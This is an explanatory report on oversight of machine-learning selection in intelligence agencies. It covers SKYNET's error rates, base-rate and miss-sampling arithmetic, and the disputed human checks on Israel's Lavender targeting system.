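# Oversight of machine-learning analytics and automated selection in intelligence agencies

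## What do intelligence agencies use machine learning for, and who reviews it?

Intelligence agencies collect far more data than their staff can read. This is especially true of agencies that intercept communications, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in the United Kingdom. Much of what they hold is bulk data, which is data about many people, most of whom are of no intelligence interest. Analysts have long used programs to pick out the small part worth their time. Some of these programs are now machine-learning models, whose rules a computer worked out from examples.

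In democracies, judges, commissioners, inspectors general, boards and parliamentary committees outside the operational chain check whether intelligence agencies follow the law. They built their methods around documents, chiefly warrants, search logs and case files. But automated selection, in which a computer chooses the people, messages or records an analyst will see, often happens before any of those documents mentions the person concerned.

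### From a phone record to an action

Suppose someone in a foreign city makes a mobile phone call, and the network stores the two phone numbers, the time and the mast that carried the signal. The example below shows roughly how an agency processes that record. Its figures are invented, and real systems differ and are kept secret.

An agency first collects communications. It may target a particular phone using a selector, or it may collect everything that crosses a network. A selector is an identifier or search term, such as a phone number, that picks out certain communications. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers targeted collection from foreigners abroad, which starts from selectors. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, also allows collection with no named target. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security,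 July 2026) gives the example of SOMALGET, an NSA programme that recorded virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas and kept the content of each for 30 days.

Programs then remove duplicates and spam from the collected data, turn speech into text and translate it. Next, a model summarises a month of one phone's records as calls per day, masts visited, nights away from home and changes of SIM card. From these it computes a score, say 0.87, which is high when the phone's pattern resembles the examples the model learned from. The score can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the owner is a terrorist only if someone has compared past scores with what turned out to be true.

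Someone has also set a threshold, the score above which the system passes a case to an analyst. If the threshold is 0.85, an analyst receives this phone's case, but at 0.90 it stays in the database and probably nobody ever looks at it. A lower threshold lets through more real targets and more innocent people, in proportions that depend heavily on how rare real targets are. Facts about the phone can't determine where the threshold should be, and the number of cases analysts have time to read may matter as much as anything else.

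The analyst who opens the case sees a phone number, perhaps with a map and a list of contacts, and decides whether to go further. Going further can mean searching other databases, requesting a warrant, alerting the police or a foreign partner, or putting the phone's owner on a list of people to strike.

### How a model learns what to look for

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021) uses a medical example to explain how a machine-learning model is trained. A specialist labels a set of retina scans as diseased or healthy, and these labelled scans are the training data. The software tries different ways of telling them apart, compares each attempt with the specialist's labels and keeps what works best. The result is the model, which the developer then tests on labelled scans that were not used in training.

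An agency can do the same with phone records in place of scans and "known courier" in place of the diagnosis, but the method is harder to apply. A writer for about:intel, a European discussion site on intelligence policy, pointed out that there are far fewer examples labelled as terrorist couriers than pictures labelled as cats. The label is also less reliable than a doctor's diagnosis, because it is itself an intelligence judgement. The same writer quotes a 2011 memo in which a GCHQ researcher conceded that highly accurate models trained on labelled examples had "surprisingly little impact in GCHQ".

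Because labelled data is scarce, agencies are drawn towards unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in unlabelled data. GCHQ gives the example of a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags strange surges that might be malware. An expert can check whether a surge is malware, but before an agency can treat people's unusual behaviour as suspicious, somebody has to decide which kinds of unusual behaviour count, and by how much.

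Reviewers can read the criteria that older tools use. A selector matches a specific phone number, and a fixed rule might select any phone that called a certain number and visited a certain town in the same week. A judge can read that rule and object to it. A learned model has no such written rule, only numerical settings, from a handful to many billions, derived from its training data. GCHQ described that data as in a way "baked in" to the finished model, and thought it very hard to understand a model without knowing what it had learned from. The agency also said it was hard or impossible to see how deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple computing units, reached a particular prediction. If engineers retrain a model on newer data, it may select different people even though nobody has rewritten a rule.

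### Three uses, and how much of each is public

Intelligence agencies use machine learning to filter, rank and generate leads. Filtering cuts down material that an agency already holds. Ranking orders people or devices so that limited attention goes to those most like known targets. Lead generation identifies a person or record that no one had asked about. One system can do all three, but the stakes differ because a bad filter loses a message, while a bad ranking singles out a person. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, similarly treats the triage of bulk material and the analysis of people's behaviour as separate uses.

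Agencies talk most freely about filtering. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in a May 2026 lecture that her agency was embedding "frontier AI", meaning the most capable current models, deeper into its operations to translate languages and "find needles in haystacks" (full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster". Leaks provide more detail. According to the about:intel writer, documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden took from the NSA show that the NSA and GCHQ had worked together on language analytics since the early 2000s. Their software transcribes intercepted speech and identifies speakers, so that analysts can search more recordings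 than anyone could listen to.

The standard example of ranking is SKYNET, known publicly from internal NSA slides. about:intel describes it as a search for terrorists' couriers that was already running in 2012. Analysts trained a model on mobile-phone data from the few couriers they knew of, then ran it over data on 55 million people in Pakistan. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees into a score. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the data. SKYNET started from everyone in the data, whereas an older technique, contact chaining, starts from a known suspect and works outwards through the people that suspect calls.

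One slide shows that the model picked out Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The about:intel article does not attribute this to inaccuracy, because a reporter who travels often and communicates securely does behave like a courier, which is the pattern the model was trained to find. The slides are good evidence that the NSA built such a system, but much weaker evidence of what the agency did with the results.

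GCHQ has itself published a tentative example of lead generation. In its 2021 paper, the agency wrote that AI could help to spot possible grooming of children in the text of messages and chat rooms. The output would be a conversation, and therefore a person, that no investigator had named in advance. GCHQ listed this as something AI "could" do and did not describe a working system. Elsewhere in the paper, it noted that most specialists advise great caution in using AI to analyse individual behaviour, which was the purpose of the NSA's SKYNET.

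Privacy International, a London campaign group, spent a year studying how UK intelligence agencies use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), it concluded that the agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement and identify targets. UK freedom-of-information law gives no access to the agencies' records, so the group worked from leaks, procurement notices and speeches. It also drew inferences from what British police forces do and extrapolated from agencies in other countries, as it explains in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*

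Only a fairly small part of Privacy International's finding is firmly established. Heads of agencies have said that they use AI to analyse large amounts of data, and in 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 mentioned summarising text and finding key information in "a sea of data". The claim that British agencies profile individuals or predict their movements is an inference from what the tools can do. The inference is reasonable, since the agencies have the data and the motive, but it doesn't establish that they use the tools this way. The group's larger claim, that AI moves agencies from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, rests on the same inference for the UK. Its legal finding is better supported because statutes are public. The group argues that broad national-security exemptions and gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main UK surveillance law, leave these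 uses with few limits.

US policy is moving towards more and faster use of AI by intelligence agencies. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the agencies to buy and deploy AI faster, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the NSA planned to regroup around five mission centres from October, including one for AI.

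### Who reviews the agencies, and what they look at

Authorising judges act before the event. In the UK a Secretary of State signs an interception warrant and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Both have to find the interception necessary for a purpose such as national security, and proportionate, which means that no less intrusive method would do and that the gain outweighs the harm to privacy. The American counterpart, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves individual orders in some cases. Under Section 702 it approves only the procedures, and the NSA chooses the targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 in 2025. (That law lapsed in June 2026; as of July the programme was running on the court's earlier approvals.)

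Commissioners inspect agencies' work after the fact. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how British agencies use their surveillance powers, advised by a panel of technical experts. Inspectors general, such as the NSA's, audit and investigate from inside the agency but outside its chain of operations. Boards review whole programmes; the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch body with access to classified information, has reviewed facial recognition at American airports. Parliamentary committees, such as the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee, examine policy, spending and operations. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance in Britain can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

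These bodies differ considerably in power, but they have mostly relied on the same few kinds of record, including warrants, which state who or what the agency wants to watch and why, and search logs. When an American analyst searches Section 702 data for a particular American, the system records the name or address the analyst types, so a reviewer can count the searches and ask for the reason behind any of them. Goitein (2026), in testimony on renewing the law, cited an official count of more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024, but said the true figure may be much higher because the FBI had not tracked all of its searches.

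Inspectors also review files by drawing a sample of cases, reading the analysts' written justifications and checking whether the evidence supports them. In the Section 702 programme, three NSA analysts check each proposed target, and the Justice Department later reviews a record of the decision. That record gives the reasons a person qualifies as a target but may well omit how their name first came up.

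### A choice made before the first record

If there was a warrant for the phone that scored 0.87, a judge approved it before the model had scored anything, and would not normally have seen a threshold. The search log starts when an analyst types in the phone's number, after the model has flagged it, and the case file is opened later still. A phone that scored 0.84 has no file. An inspector who samples files, however carefully, therefore reads only about people the model selected and learns nothing about the real targets it missed.

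Language models pose a particular problem for search logs. Just Security's July 2026 article argues that the American limits on searches apply when someone enters an identifier for a particular American, whereas a language model matches on meaning. An analyst could ask who is organising a protest, and the model could return a person whose messages never contain the word "protest" and whose name nobody typed. An agency could still log the search by storing the question, the model version and the names returned, but rules that depend on a typed identifier do not clearly require it to.

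Reviewers can read some records made before the software selects anything or an analyst acts. GCHQ says that it assesses necessity and proportionality before it uses operational data to train or test AI, and again before it runs the software on operational datasets, and that IPCO can audit these assessments. The assessments contain a justification, but whether the model behaves as assumed in the justification depends on the training data, the settings and the threshold.

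The agencies also rely on analysts to check what the systems select. GCHQ wants its systems to highlight material for people to judge, and the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in remarks that ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that model output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check". An analyst can reject a wrong selection at that stage but can't restore a case that fell below the selection threshold.

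Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, calls the use of AI in secret national-security work a "double black box". The outer box is classification, which hides decisions from the public and largely from legislators and courts. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and, often, programmers cannot tell why it made a given recommendation. In Just Security, Deeks argued that this combination worsens each familiar difficulty of oversight. Reviewers who already struggle to learn what an agency did must also work out whether the tool complied with the law, how good its predictions were and who is responsible for its errors. Without accusing officials of bad faith, Deeks worries that secrecy leads to sloppiness and group-think, for which the usual remedy is scrutiny by outsiders.

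In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks argues that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a contractor trained it, and that members of Congress may not know that AI contributed to a key intelligence report. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, agrees about these problems but doubts some of the remedies. Deeks proposes that the executive branch notify Congress of certain uses of AI, much as it now reports covert actions. Patel objects that such duties presume a discrete, identifiable act, while some AI systems run continuously in the background. Warrants and search logs have the same problem because they are also tied to specific events.

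Two categories may be too few. The about:intel article uses three, taken from the scholar Jenna Burrell: secrecy, the gap in technical knowledge between specialists and everyone else, and the inscrutability of the model itself. The knowledge gap deserves its own category because it calls for a different remedy. Public debate and disclosure can reduce secrecy, while an oversight body can narrow the knowledge gap by hiring engineers. The writer doubts that even a skilled audit of the code would overcome the model's inscrutability.

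## How often is a model that looks for rare targets wrong?

A reviewer who can't follow a model's reasoning can still ask how often the model is wrong. The answer takes at least two numbers, because a model that selects people makes two kinds of mistake. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of non-targets that it selects. Its miss rate, m, is the share of targets that it fails to select.

An analyst reviewing a selected case wants to know how likely the person is to be a real target. The share of selected cases that are real targets is the model's precision. It depends on both error rates and on the base rate, p, which is the share of real targets in the population searched. When targets are very rare, even a model with a tiny false-alarm rate can be wrong about nearly everyone it selects.

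### From error rates to precision

Suppose a model searches N people, of whom Np are real targets. It misses a share m of those, so it correctly selects Np(1 − m). The other N(1 − p) people are not targets, and the model wrongly selects a share f of them, which makes N(1 − p)f false alarms. Precision is the number of correct selections divided by the number of all selections. N appears in every term and cancels out:

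precision = p(1 − m) / ( p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f )

Precision is the fraction of the model's selections that are targets. It equals the share of the whole population that the model correctly selects, divided by the share that it selects in total, correctly or wrongly.

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, can be used to calculate how often a model that selects rare targets is wrong. Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies it to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it finds.

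For a small network, Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of the intruders' records, that share would fall to 58 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, the share would be about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection. When targets are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. The same arithmetic applies to any search for a few people in a large crowd, including the automated screening of air passengers.

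A model with low precision can still be useful. The model in *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) searched 970 laboratory measurements for a rare event that occurred in 13 of them. It found 12 of the 13 and wrongly picked out 77 others, so only 13 per cent of its selections were right. But the researchers had 89 measurements to check by hand instead of 970. Unlike a second look at a graph, though, a second look at a person may harm them.

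Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is misleading when targets are rare. If one person in 55,000 is a target, a model that never selects anyone is 99.998 per cent accurate.

### What the SKYNET figures imply

SKYNET, the NSA's search for al-Qaeda couriers among Pakistani phone users, is one of the few cases in which an agency's own error rates have become public. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the 20 NSA slides, dated June 2012, that contain the error rates. The slides count about 55 million selectors (here, phone identifiers) that were seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Because one person may use several phones, the number of people may be lower than the 55 million that later accounts often give.

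The analysts had seven known courier phones. They described each phone by 80 measures of its movements, contacts and daily pattern of use. To test the model, they hid one courier phone and trained the model on the other six and on 100,000 random phones, which they assumed to be innocent. They checked how highly the model scored the hidden phone, and repeated this for each of the seven. They then took the threshold at which the model missed half the couriers and calculated the share of random phones that scored above it.

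The analysts' first method looked for phones close to the couriers' average behaviour and wrongly selected 20 per cent of the random phones. A random forest wrongly selected 0.18 per cent. After the analysts added more courier examples to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

Turning these rates into a precision takes a base rate, and the slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were. Assume 1,000. With a 50 per cent miss rate, the model finds 500 of them. At the lower false-alarm rate it also selects about 4,400 of the other 54,999,000 phones, so roughly 10 per cent of its 4,900 selections are right. At the higher rate it produces about 99,000 false alarms, and precision is about 0.5 per cent. Much depends on the assumed number:

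| Assumed couriers | Couriers found | Precision at f = 0.18% (about 99,000 false alarms) | Precision at f = 0.008% (about 4,400 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gave 99,000 as the number of false positives. That is right for the earlier random forest, but the later one would have produced less than a twentieth as many.

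The lower rate is uncertain, however. If it comes from the 100,000 random phones, it represents eight of them. By chance alone, a count of eight is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000, or 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms in 55 million. The miss rate is much less certain because it rests on seven phones. A model that misses three of seven could have a true miss rate of about 10 to 82 per cent. Even that range assumes that the seven were a random sample of all couriers, which is unlikely because the agency had already found these phones.

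Another measure in the NSA's results table, mean reciprocal rank, got worse after the analysts added the extra examples, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. Each courier scores 1 for coming first in the ranked list, a half for second and a tenth for tenth, and the measure is the average of these scores. With only seven couriers, one slipping from second place to fourth would be enough to cause that fall.

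Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the testing when Ars Technica examined the slides. According to Popular Science, Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that the NSA's estimate was worthless if the same records were used for both. Ball told SC Magazine, more mildly, that random forests are a good method but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The analysts hid each courier phone before testing on it, according to the slides, which partly answers the objection about reusing records. The slides don't make clear whether the random phones in the test were different from those in the training data. Ball's objection about the small number of known terrorists still holds, because no testing method can establish much from seven examples.

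Others replied that a SKYNET score was probably only a reason to look more closely. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether the scores played any part in choosing drone strike targets. The article itself describes it as much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources feeding human decisions. A second set of NSA slides gives some direct support for this. According to *SKYNET* (2015), a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, the automated analysis came before a stage called "analytic triage". But it isn't clear from that term how much weight a score carried, and the NSA declined to explain to The Intercept (2015) how it used the results.

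If the reply is right, the order of the list matters more than the total number of false alarms, since analysts who read only the top 500 cases can see at most 500 false alarms. The NSA checked its top 500 by counting how many were already "tasked" (under surveillance). It found 21, when a random list would have contained fewer than one, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track. This is real evidence that the model agreed with the NSA's earlier choices. But as The Intercept notes, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service, so the model was finding people who interested the NSA but were not necessarily couriers.

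### Why misses are hard to count

Agencies have no case files on the targets that a model misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proved that checking selected cases, however many, cannot put a useful upper limit on how many targets the model missed. Setting such a limit requires sampling the cases that the model rejected.

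Suppose a reviewer draws 3,000 rejected records at random, checks each one and finds no target. If a share q of all rejected records were targets, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − q)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The reviewer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that targets make up less than about 0.1 per cent of the rejected records. If each record is one person and there are 55 million of them, the model could still have missed up to about 55,000 targets.

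Such a sample would hardly help distinguish a mediocre model from a worthless one. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, if the model missed half of the couriers, a sample of 3,000 rejected records would contain none of them about 97% of the time. If the model missed all of them, the sample would still contain none about 95% of the time.

Sampling works much better when targets are common. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, notes that if 1 per cent of records match, a sample of 1,000 will contain no matches only about once in 23,000 tries. When a sample contains no matches, the service displays "fewer than" an upper limit instead of zero. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned that without such a limit a small sample can misleadingly suggest that a search has missed nothing.

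Lawyers who use software to sift documents for court cases have had a similar problem. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), some of them came to favour samples of 2,399 documents, because a sample of that size estimates the share of relevant material left behind to within 2 percentage points. That margin may be tolerable in a lawsuit, but 2 per cent of 55 million is 1.1 million.

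A large enough sample would solve the statistical problem. To show that SKYNET had missed fewer than 500 couriers, a reviewer would need to check about 330,000 rejected phones and find no courier among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that, under any design, the number of checks must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the rejected pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. Each check would intrude on someone whom nobody suspects, and the reviewer would have to justify that intrusion.

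One shortcut is to sample where targets are most likely to be. The method in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) concentrates on records with higher scores because a uniform sample will contain few or no rare cases. For the phone in the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.85, a reviewer might look mainly at scores between 0.75 and 0.85. This finds near misses, but it probably won't find a courier who behaves unlike the known ones and scores 0.1.

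Another shortcut is to give the model targets that the agency already knows about and count how many it selects, but this requires enough known targets. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a study of software that scans AI test logs for rule violations, found that collecting enough known cases is the main difficulty when they are rare. Known cases also tend to be easier to detect. In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026), every version of a model that searched satellite radar images for waves below the sea surface missed the same 34 confirmed examples. The researchers treated that number as a minimum because their examples came from cases that had already been verified.

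### Labels, drift, unequal errors and feedback

All of these calculations assume that someone knows which cases are real targets, but that can be doubtful, as it is for SKYNET's most famous result. Of the phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist. According to The Intercept, Zaidan already had a number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists, and an NSA slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda without giving any evidence. Zaidan "absolutely" denied it. The NSA presented the result as a success, but it was a false alarm if the label was wrong, and even a correct label would not necessarily mean that the model had found a courier.

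GCHQ's *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* (2011) attributes machine learning's small impact mainly to the difficulty of labelling examples. An analyst may need to read or hear messages before labelling a phone, but the agency held content for only a small fraction of the phones in its metadata (the records of who contacted whom, when and where). Those phones were not a random sample, so the error rates of a model trained on them may not hold for other people's phones.

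Gaps in collection can also cause a model to make errors. GCHQ's researchers noted that a count of zero may mean only that the agency missed the activity. The second set of SKYNET slides, also published by The Intercept, lists low use with "incoming calls only" among the behaviours of interest. If the NSA had not collected a phone's outgoing calls, the phone could therefore have looked more like a courier's.

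SKYNET's extra training examples were also weak because of how the analysts chose them. The analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. A phone could presumably qualify because it appeared in the same report as a courier, even if its user was not one. The model also measured travel, so the filter favoured examples that were easy to tell apart from random phones. If any of them also served as test cases, part of the improvement from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent came from the filter.

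Some labels don't correspond to a definite fact. Miranda Bogen told the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that a model trained to recognise "suspicious activity" will reproduce the subjectivity of that judgement (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024). More data of the same kind wouldn't remove that subjectivity.

Error rates also change after testing. GCHQ's researchers concluded that any model needs periodic retraining because communications and the agency's data change over time, which is called "concept drift". People change phones and tariffs, and couriers who have read about SKYNET can leave their phones at home. Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter when targets are rare. If SKYNET's rate had risen from 0.008 to 0.02 per cent, it would have wrongly selected 11,000 phones instead of 4,400. If there were 1,000 couriers, precision would have fallen from 10 to about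 4 per cent.

An average rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 550,000 of the 55 million phones belong to people who travel for a living, such as lorry drivers, traders and reporters, and the model wrongly selects 0.4 per cent of them and 0.004 per cent of everyone else. Each group then accounts for about 2,200 false alarms. The overall rate is still 0.008 per cent, but a traveller is a hundred times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly selected.

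Results also differ by language and dialect. The about:intel article notes that software is still worse at recognising regional Arabic, Russian or Mandarin than English or French. Bogen cites a study in which language models were more likely to suggest convictions and death sentences for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English. Bogen adds that common performance and safety tests are unlikely to detect many such biases.

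Some errors follow no pattern. Training involves chance, and Bogen cites research in which predictions for some people varied so much that they were effectively random. Retraining a model on the same evidence could change whether those people come under suspicion.

A model's mistakes can carry over to the next model if the cases it selects become training data. Suppose a model is more likely to select people who travel a lot. Analysts investigate those people, write reports about them and label some as suspects, but never label similar people who travel less. The next model will then link travel even more strongly with being a suspect. *The ghost in the machine* (Grossman, 2017), an article about Ball's work, gives the example of predictive policing, which finds patterns in police records rather than in crime itself. SKYNET's keyword search shows how such a loop could have started at the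 NSA, although the slides contain no evidence that one did.

Bogen raised the same possibility for Section 702. A model could nominate new surveillance targets because they resemble the hundreds of thousands of people targeted in the past. If reviewers measured its success by how many nominations analysts accepted, a model that had merely learned the analysts' habits would score very well. Adding randomly chosen unselected cases to the training data would weaken this feedback loop, but it would take as much time and intrude on privacy as much as sampling for misses.

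### Which figures should a reviewer ask for?

Raw counts are more useful than percentages because a reviewer can use them to work out every rate and its uncertainty. A "50 per cent miss rate" could come from seven phones or 7,000. All the figures should refer to the threshold the agency actually uses. Bogen advises checking whether staff have lowered it, as the Israeli military reportedly did with Lavender, its system for selecting targets.

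| Figure to request | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Numbers of cases scored, selected, opened by an analyst and confirmed as targets | A short list may reflect a lack of analysts, and the number opened leaves out people whom the model selected but nobody has looked at yet. |
| False-alarm rate, with the number and origin of the non-targets tested | The rate looks better if the test uses people who are easy to rule out. SKYNET's first method did much worse against phones that had stayed in the region. |
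| Miss rate, with the number of known targets tested and how the agency found them | Targets found by earlier searches probably resemble what the model already looks for. |
| Precision, with the agency's definition of a confirmed target | It rises if analysts confirm cases too readily, or if "confirmed" only means "already under surveillance". |
| Number of rejected cases sampled, targets found among them, and the upper limit on misses | "None found" sounds like "none missed". |
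| Both error rates for each language, region and occupation that matters | Small groups give unreliable rates, and the agency may have to collect more personal data to measure them. |
| The same figures for each month and each retrained version | Steady results on an old test set can hide a decline on current data. |

A reviewer can also check these figures against one another. Suppose an agency scores 55 million phones, selects 4,900 and reports a precision of 80 per cent. That precision implies only 980 false alarms, or about 0.002 per cent of the phones scored. If the agency's own test measured a rate of 0.008 per cent, the reviewer would expect about 4,400 false alarms. Either the test population differed from the real one, or analysts are confirming people who are not targets.

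## Does a human check of each result catch the model's errors?

Agencies, including the NSA, often respond to worries about false alarms by saying that a person makes the final decision. European courts have ruled that some automated screening is lawful only if a person re-examines the results individually. How many errors the person catches depends largely on what evidence they see and what happens when they reject a result.

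### What a check needs

Suppose a model selects 1,000 phones, of which 100 belong to real targets. An analyst who rejects 90 per cent of the non-targets and keeps 90 per cent of the targets passes on 90 of each, so half of the approved cases are right. A second analyst, equally good but working from different evidence, would pass on 81 targets and 9 non-targets. The two checks would raise precision from 10 to 90 per cent but lose 19 targets. If the second analyst looks at the same map and contact list as the first, though, both will probably make the same mistakes, and a third analyst won't help much either.

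The model may have used the same map and contact list that the analyst uses to check its result. A reporter who travels like a courier gets a high score from the model and also looks like a courier on the analyst's map. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs information the model did not have, such as the content of a call, the name of an employer or a report from a human source.

Analysts need time to find and read such evidence, and the authority to reject a case. If rejecting a case requires a written explanation but approving it takes one click, they will tend to approve doubtful cases. They also need to learn which of their past approvals were wrong. In intelligence work they may never find out, because a file on an innocent person can stay open for years without anything disproving the suspicion.

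### The check on Lavender's targets

The fullest public account of such a check concerns Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

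About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. They judged 90 per cent correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to ask why Lavender had marked a person or look at the raw intelligence.

A random sample is a sound way to estimate precision. If it contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000 people. But the estimate applied only to the threshold then in use. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that the system then brought up police officers and civil defence workers. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed civilians, whereas the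 strikes were meant for its military wing. An individual check is meant to identify the wrong names, which even a perfect estimate of the average error rate can't do.

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The only check was that the target was a man, which an officer could usually tell from the voice. The army assumed that a selected woman had to be a mistake because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check would have caught some errors, but it could not catch the one B. described as the most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. It would also have passed a man who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

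Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time in a war, and accepted that civilians would die by mistake. B.'s point has some force, since angry people may well judge worse than a model, but it supports relying on the model and doesn't show that the 20-second check is a safeguard.

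### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they describe Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. They deny using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and say their directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

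The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The army had first used it in 2021. The commander said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and stressed that people make the decisions.

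The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote that they had interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony, so the film is only partly independent support for the 2024 investigation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers in the film described an AI-assisted system that identified targets using data from thousands of hacked phones.

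The IDF replied that only humans select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify who the anonymous witnesses were. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official who had not seen the whole film described seven stages: analysis, verification by a separate intelligence officer, operational planning, legal review, a commander's decision, a last look at current intelligence and a review after the strike. The official said the witnesses had worked only in the first stage. By October the military was calling Lavender a database that "assists intelligence analysts" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*). In the same response, the military said that assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Those reviews could give analysts the feedback they need, if the findings about mistaken identity reach them.

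Both sides agree that a person approved each strike. They disagree about what that person examined, perhaps partly because the IDF cite their directives while the officers describe what they did. The seven stages don't settle the question. As the official described them, planners, lawyers and commanders deal mostly with weapons, legality and expected civilian deaths, while the verifying officer in the second stage decides whether the intelligence supports the target. If that officer only listened for a man's voice, those involved later had little chance to correct a mistaken identification. Surveillance just before a strike might reveal the mistake, but it would more easily show who was in a house than whether they belonged to Hamas.

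No outside body appears to have published an examination of Lavender's logs. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' account, and the Royal United Services Institute's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that no one could fully judge such reports unless the IDF gave full access to its systems. Outside assessments have still been critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Kurz (2026) interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Neither assessment is an official finding. The most useful missing evidence is how long each case stayed open on an officer's screen and which records the officer opened.

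### Why people accept wrong advice

More time might not have been enough, because people tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have the evidence to see that it is wrong (automation bias).

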